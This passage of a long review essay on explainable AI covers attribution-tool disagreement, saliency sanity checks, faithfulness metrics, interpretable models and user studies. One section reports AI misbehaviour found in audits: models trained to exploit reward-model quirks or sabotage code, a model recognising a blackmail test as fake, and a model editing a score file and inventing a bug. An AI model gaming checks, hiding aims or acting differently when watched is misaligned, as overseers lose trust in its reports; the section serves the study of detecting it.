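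They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four tools based on gradients. One of the four, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. The first test used a neural network trained to predict COMPAS scores, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In ten of the fifteen pairs of tools, the two tools ranked the features in largely opposite orders for several defendants. The tools generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank less than 10 percent of the time. On images, agreement depended on whether the tools scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001.

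Another 25 people, from universities and industry, compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When the two disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time. In about a third of their reasons, they cited the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and in another third they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. An engineer who works this way may keep "short credit history" and reject the true reason, the postcode. Fourteen participants had met conflicting explanations in their own work, and only two of them proposed measuring faithfulness to settle the conflicts.

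Later work has tried to separate harmless disagreement from worrying disagreement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a conflict is informative only if both tools explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing inputs the same way. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. A tool that ranks features differently on a second run with the same settings is more troubling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when bands replace a continuous number, such as age groups instead of exact ages. With five or more bands, LIME's rankings changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. SHAP's scores shifted a great deal in up to 94 percent of cases where the predicted class stayed the same, but the shifts mostly changed the size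 of the scores, not which feature came first.

Two explanation tools can agree on most of the top features and still disagree on one that matters to an applicant. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The study warns against averaging the two rankings, because this produces a third ranking that neither tool supports.

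SHAP scores can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that they can differ even between models that make the same predictions. Two banks could therefore refuse the same applicant and give her different reasons, each accurate for that bank's model.

### Scrambled networks

Some tools fail more completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a saliency map for a trained image classifier. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output end, and made the map again. If the map describes what the network learned, it should change when those weights are replaced.

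Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network they scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by a sharp one from Guided Backpropagation. An engineer could not use either of these last two methods to find a fault in the weights, since the map would look the same with or without the fault.

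In a second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. They explain the logic with CT scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

After the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but which pixels it marked as counting for or against the label had become random. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, which leaves the image itself visible in the map. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using the network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency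 maps. If a doctor sees a map that neatly follows the outline of a lung, it may reflect little more than the edges in the X-ray.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a random network, so it passed, as plain gradients did. Passing also proves less than failing, because a tool that produced pure noise would pass.

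Developers now run the test on new methods. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a new image model changed substantially when its weights did. The same idea has exposed a problem in research on language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people or programs then try to label. In many settings, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on random networks or on trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

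### Measuring faithfulness

Randomisation shows whether an explanation depends on the model, but not how accurately it describes the model. For that, researchers usually change the input and watch the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three such measures:

- Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the tester removes the features that the explanation names. A larger fall is better.
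- Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those features. A smaller fall is better.
- Infidelity is the gap between the changes in output that the scores predict and the changes that occur. A smaller gap is better.

The measures can contradict each other, even for the loan model. Suppose one explanation attributes the applicant's 40 percent risk mainly to debt and low income, and another attributes it to debt and the missed payment.

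| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and low income | 40 − 16 = 24 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Debt and missed payment | 40 − 14 = 26 | 40 − 24 = 16 |

The first explanation is more faithful when measured by sufficiency, and the second when measured by comprehensiveness. Infidelity scores depend on how many inputs the tester changes at once. The scores from removing one problem at a time (20 for debt, 16 for income and 10 for the missed payment) predict the effect of each single removal exactly, but they imply that removing all three would cut the risk by 46 points, when it actually falls by 30. Shapley values add up to the correct 30 but are almost 7 points off for removing debt alone. One good faithfulness figure from a vendor therefore tells a buyer little unless it measures what the buyer wants to know.

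Deleting features also creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If a tester covers half a photograph in grey squares, the network may be reacting to the squares. The ROAR benchmark ("remove and retrain") addresses this by deleting the supposedly important features from the training data and retraining the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recounts ROAR's finding that many popular methods identified important features no better than chance. But the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining, and Krishna and colleagues point out that people who use these tools often have no access to the model, let alone the means to retrain it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another bias in deletion tests on language models. Different methods spread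 their scores differently, so the test deletes more information for some than for others. The paper corrects for this before comparing them.

Comparing explanations with human judgement doesn't show whether they describe what the model does. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* also describes a benchmark on chest X-rays in which seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. The maps may still have accurately shown what the model relied on, as with the network that recognises boats partly by the water.

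Explanations are hard to check because, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes, nobody has the correct scores for a real black-box model. Researchers can instead test tools on models simple enough that they know the answer. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a bug found during development, in which its program read the wrong part of LIME's output and reversed the direction of every effect. The program now runs LIME on a model whose output always rises with a certain input and checks that the input's score is positive. Such a test can't show that a tool is right about a large network, but it catches mistakes that would otherwise produce confident explanations with the effects reversed.

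A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model use other inputs. For instance, the brightness of a scan may be unrelated to disease, yet a network may need it to judge how dark a lesion really is. A tool that gives brightness a high score correctly shows that the network uses it, but a doctor could take the score to mean that brightness is a symptom.

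### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that a positive score does not necessarily mean that more of an input would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the input. People often assume both. The proof covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve.

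A model with a single input, the amount of debt, shows the problem. An applicant who owes 5,000 euros has a predicted risk of 20 percent, while the reference applicant, who owes nothing, has a risk of 10 percent. Completeness requires a score of +10 for debt. In one model, risk rises steadily between these two points, so paying off 500 euros would lower the applicant's risk to 19 percent. In another, risk rises to 25 percent at 4,000 euros and then falls steadily, so paying off 500 euros would raise her risk to 22.5 percent. Debt gets the same score in both models because the score depends only on the risks at the two end points.

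The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the family has both. Suppose a user has to decide from the score alone whether the output is rising or falling. If sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling output and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising one, then

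sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved individual inputs up and down by a tenth of their range, recorded how the output changed, and tested whether the scores could have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

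Researchers have made this mistake in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Under the theorem, values near zero do not justify that conclusion.

Despite this result, the scores do reveal the model's behaviour if it is linear, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. SHAP still divides up the difference from the baseline correctly, which is all it is defined to do. Anyone who can query the model can also try the change directly. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect whether a model responds to a group of ten pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The applicant who wants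 to know what paying off 500 euros would do needs only one query.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete means, roughly, that the ranking puts every pair in order. Suppose income and rent carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate one that relies on rent. A faithful ranking then changes from run to run, and a stable one is wrong about one of the models unless it declares a tie. A bank that retrains its model every month can therefore expect its stated reasons to change even if its decisions hardly do.

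### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends avoiding these problems by building interpretable models. Her main argument is that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

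Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may use the wrong inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. People can also construct explanations that hide a model's use of a protected characteristic.

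An explanation can be exactly true of a model without describing all of it. "With lower debt, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the loan model even though it leaves out most of the table. The claim that every explanation must be wrong therefore works against surrogates, which are meant to imitate a whole model, but not against a narrow explanation like this one. Rudin's better objection is that narrow explanations can be true and still tell people too little. She shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. They show which parts of the photograph the network used as evidence, but not why it would choose "dog" over "flute".

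Her practical case rests on COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules himself, and clerks have fewer entries to get wrong. If they make a mistake in 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

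Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more than that. She proposes that organisations that introduce black boxes should at least have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

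Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support her, with small exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network matched the standard black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly below the best of them on three others. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. That paper defends the black box on the grounds that predictors built from its explanations lost little accuracy. Whether a gap of 0.017 justifies a black box depends on how serious an error would be. A bank may well accept the lower score to give applicants reasons they can check.

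Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. A scorecard can't sensibly award points for single pixels, which mean nothing on their own, or for most single words in a doctor's notes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but that deep networks generally perform best where data is plentiful. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare parts of an image with known cases. A network built this way is still much less transparent than a model made up of three rules.

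Models considered interpretable may also be unreadable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that additive models with pairs of inputs often learn curves and contours too jagged for a specialist to compare with what she knows about the subject. Koike's simpler version, which restricts each pair to a smooth hill-shaped curve, matched standard additive models on six datasets and came close to the more complicated ones.

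A readable model also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the inputs and predictions of the eight-feature model, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

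The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the error, but in the first two experiments they corrected it less than people who couldn't see it. The gap almost disappeared in the fourth experiment, when the researchers added a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

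## Do explanations help engineers find faults?

Most people who use explanation tools at work are engineers looking for faults in their own models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use the tools. Most of them struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and hoped explanations would narrow the search. Some wanted a warning when incoming data drifted from the training data, and those in finance needed evidence for the internal audits their regulators require.

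The other 30 or so described how organisations were already using explanations. Feature attribution was the most common kind, usually with Shapley values, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation. Of the eight examples of use the paper lists, five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served applicants or anyone else affected by a decision.

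The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the company. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, some might leak private data, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. Explanations also often conflicted with what specialists believed, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Engineers can investigate these conflicts to look for faults, though they would confuse a customer.

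Most of the organisations in the sample that used explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, so the sample was not random. More recent evidence is scarce. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) draws on interviews with engineers and product owners at news organisations in several countries. It still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging, and describes research on engineers' needs in its own field as sparse.

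Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treated the specialists' judgement as correct and looked for faults where the explanation departed from it. Organisations that debug this way are likely to miss any fault whose explanation looks sensible, as are the data scientists who chose between conflicting explanations by intuition.

### X-ray models that read the lettering

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources,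 such as the lettering style, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

The network did well on new images from the same sources. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, it lost half its predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better, and the results didn't improve when Spanish patients counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. So the network had probably learned something specific to the original sources, but the test couldn't show what it was.

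The researchers then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side and arrows drawn on the published images. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted area was the diaphragm.

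The team's second tool was a pair of image-generating networks trained to produce counterfactual pictures, making negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed how opaque the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the image.

To confirm that the original network used the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, none of the random swaps had a larger effect on the positive image, and only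 four did on the negative one.

The team ran a similar test on the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the positive images. When they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, the network's predicted odds of COVID rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they prove only that a marker or a shoulder can change the network's prediction. The loss of performance in Spain suggests that such shortcuts mattered across the whole dataset.

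Testing at another hospital would not have caught every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, just as well at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID in both places, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. To rule this out, an engineer has to check what the network uses as well as how often it is right.

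Without the swaps, the maps would not have shown whether the network relied on shortcuts. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also found maps that highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, along with the lower lungs, where a doctor would look. It could conclude only that the network was "possibly" relying on shortcuts.

### Faults that nobody suspects

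DeGrave's team knew what sort of fault to look for, because they knew their data came from two sources and an earlier study had already found a pneumonia model using text on X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help an engineer who didn't know what to look for.

In one study, researchers deliberately created faulty models by adding a visual cue to the training images of one class. In one dataset, where models estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the cue. The researchers then measured how often adding the cue to a new image switched the prediction to the class that went with it. They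 counted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85 percent of the time and as sound if it happened less than 10 percent.

When the tag was in the image, the faulty model's saliency maps highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that showed only the tag. An engineer who already suspected the tag could have used the maps to confirm the suspicion. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it.

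The maps also produced false alarms. Even when a sound model ignored the tag, its maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map for a faulty model. A tag has sharp edges, and the tests on scrambled networks showed that some saliency methods highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The researchers compared the two models' maps on such images and concluded that the maps gave no clear sign of the fault. But the maps did differ, which weakens this evidence. For three of the four saliency methods, the similarity was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses another measure and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Still, an engineer with only one model has no fault-free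 version to compare it with, so she can't use such differences to tell that anything is wrong.

The researchers also tested people. They showed 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. Some saw saliency maps, some saw scores for named concepts such as "stripes", some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

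| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When participants had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. That is some help, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the influential training images lowered the sound model's rating by just as much. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and a score for the concept in question. A tool can calculate such a score only after someone has thought of the concept, such as "stripes".

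### Data scientists and their charts

Models that use tables of named inputs should be easier to explain than image classifiers, which are a hard case. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Six participants had an additive model, and five had SHAP charts for a black box of similar accuracy. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

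On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six faults, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. The group rated their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

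One of the problems was an error in the ages. For 10 percent of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the true age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the charts showed a spike there. Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. Another saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant took the spike as a fact about 38-year-olds, when the chart only showed how the model behaved.

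One participant with SHAP ran a separate check by comparing average ages in the data. The averages agreed with the chart, and the participant reported full confidence, but the check couldn't have revealed the error because it used the same altered ages. Two others gave up on the tools, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores. Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

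A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience produced similar results on a larger scale. Half saw the real charts, and the other half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important appeared at the top and the most important at the bottom. People with the false charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, only 18 percent gave the model a low rating for readiness.

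Few participants understood the charts. When asked what the score axis meant, 5.6 percent gave an accurate answer for the charts of single decisions and 1.9 percent for the charts of the whole model. About half didn't know, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models. However, they didn't make people more likely to voice suspicions about the data.

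Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants who gave low ratings tended to treat the charts as a reason to investigate, and wanted further tests before recommending anything. The survey didn't let them explore the data or the model, so it probably understates what a careful engineer can do at work. However, the 11 data scientists in the first study did have the data in front of them.

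### Tools that look inside the network

SHAP and saliency maps relate a model's output to its input. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the network's internal parts to try to work out what happens in between. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model stores many concepts as overlapping patterns.

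A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the activations x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where each d is a fixed pattern, each f says how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the f's, so that only a few patterns are active at once. Suppose a layer has just two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the patterns "invoice" (1, 0), "threat" (0, 1) and "deadline" (0.7, 0.7). The activations (2.1, 2.1) could be "invoice" and "threat" at 2.1 each, with a total of 4.2, or "deadline" at 3. The penalty favours "deadline". In practice the patterns come without names, and people or programs label them by looking at the texts that activate them.

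Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer affect features in later ones. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace may lead from a "Dallas" feature through a "Texas" feature to the answer "Austin". An engineer can then replace the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".

The third approach is to train a second model to interpret the activations. The simplest version, called a linear probe, is the logistic regression that banks use for credit scoring, with activations as inputs instead of income and debt. An engineer collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits weights that tell them apart. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. These answers are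 easy to read, but they are the second model's predictions and can be wrong.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared two of these approaches at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector had not seen in training. Simple probes on the raw activations did better than probes on the autoencoder's features, and the team moved much of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. This is good evidence for using simple probes when a company wants to detect a known kind of misuse. It is weaker evidence about unknown faults, because a probe needs labelled examples of what to look for, whereas an autoencoder lists features without anyone specifying them first.

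### Searching a model for a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a language model to have a fault and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Language models learn partly from a reward model, a program that scores their answers during training, and reward models have quirks. The researchers trained their model to exploit such quirks, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong.

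The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data. So the exercise shows that access to a model's internals and data helps, but not how much interpretability contributed to the success. The teams also knew that there was something to find, which is a large hint by the standards of Adebayo's experiment.

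The Jacobian lens, a newer tool from the same company, translates a model's activations into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens works in three steps.

1. For a given layer, it calculates how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones.
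2. It averages these effects over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for the layer. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text.
3. It multiplies the current activations h by J, and uses the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of these words are mostly unreadable.

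The researchers checked the words the lens shows by changing the corresponding patterns inside the model. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but kept writing fluent Spanish, so the lens shows only part of what the model computes.

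The researchers then applied the lens to a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers removed these and related patterns, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. A safety team that saw only the original 180 runs would have trusted them too much.

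But the same word can mean different things. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to refer to the scenario. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some software and was inserting an invented one. Someone who saw only the word could think the model was detecting a deception or committing one. The researchers used the surrounding text to choose between these readings, so their choice is a judgement of plausibility unless they also remove the pattern and see what changes.

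The researchers also had a sound model for comparison, which provided another check. Colleagues had trained a model that came to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of that model's answers, but nothing similar for the unmodified model. In a model trained to write answers that flawed reward models would score highly, as in the 2025 exercise, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

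Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful planning passes through the patterns the lens can read. A model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without them, and the lens has trouble with concepts that can't be expressed in a single token, the unit of text a model works with. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, and his response appears with those of other invited experts in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *J-Space*, a walkthrough on the Hugging Face site, also reproduces a small example.

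Companies have begun to use such tools when they assess models before release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, described an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios, but Anthropic still released it. The later examples from Opus 4.6 come from transcripts of its pre-release audit. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, while the lens showed "manipulation". Anyone reading the transcript could see the edit, so the lens added evidence about whether it was a mistake. That evidence may help engineers decide how to retrain a model, but it is a smaller contribution than finding a danger that other tests had missed. The blackmail experiment comes closer to doing that.

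### Changing the model and looking again

Engineers misread explanations about as readily as anyone else, but they can treat an explanation as a guess and test it. For example, the engineer at the bank whose tool ranks the branch code above the applicant's income can spend an afternoon swapping branch codes between a thousand old applications and counting how many decisions change. She can also swap an unimportant field as a control, as DeGrave's team did with random patches. If swapping branch codes changes no more decisions than swapping the control field, the explanation was misleading.

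If it changes many more, she can look for the reason in the data. Perhaps one branch uploaded only the files of customers who had defaulted. She adds the missing files, retrains the model, and runs the explanation and the swap again. The postcode may now rank highest because it carries much of the same information as the branch code. If so, the repair isn't finished. She also needs to test the model on customers from a branch that contributed no training data. Otherwise she could repeat the mistake of the data scientist who checked the altered ages against themselves.

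None of this helps an engineer find a fault she never thinks to test for, and the evidence that explanations will suggest one to her is weak. Still, she has time to follow up a wrong lead, since no applicant is waiting for her answer. The loan officer sees the same ranking while he is working on one application, with a decision due. He can't retrain the model or swap a thousand branch codes, and he may not learn for years whether the borrower repaid.

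## Do explanations help people who decide with AI advice?

A loan officer can misuse a model's advice by rejecting it when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. An explanation may make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common, so researchers have to count both to know whether it helped.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. The officer decides 100 such cases with only the AI's advice, and another 100 with its advice and explanations.

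| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 20) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 81 | 80 |

The explanations raise his accuracy from 74 to 81 percent, but he would have scored 80 percent by accepting every answer without opening the file. Their vendor could truthfully advertise a seven-point gain. Yet with the explanations he catches only a quarter of the AI's errors, down from half, and catching errors is the main reason for having him there.

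Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, r the share of its right answers that he accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that he accepts. Then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

With explanations, r rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and w from 0.5 to 0.75. Because the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the rise in r adds 12 points to his accuracy and the rise in w subtracts only 5. If the AI were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower his accuracy from 65 to 60 percent. The two effects would cancel out if the AI were right 62.5 percent of the time. In an experiment with a very accurate AI, almost any explanation that makes people follow its advice more often will therefore look useful.

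How much damage each kind of mistake does also matters. With explanations, the officer rejects 12 fewer right answers but accepts 5 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the bank is better off without the explanations.

The explanations made him readier to agree with the AI, but also somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. His rejections of wrong answers fell by half, so he now accepts more of them, but his rejections of right answers fell by three-quarters, from 16 to 4. If the explanations had only made him readier to agree, both would have fallen by the same proportion.

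### The average over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. The tasks differed, so Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of participants' accuracy.

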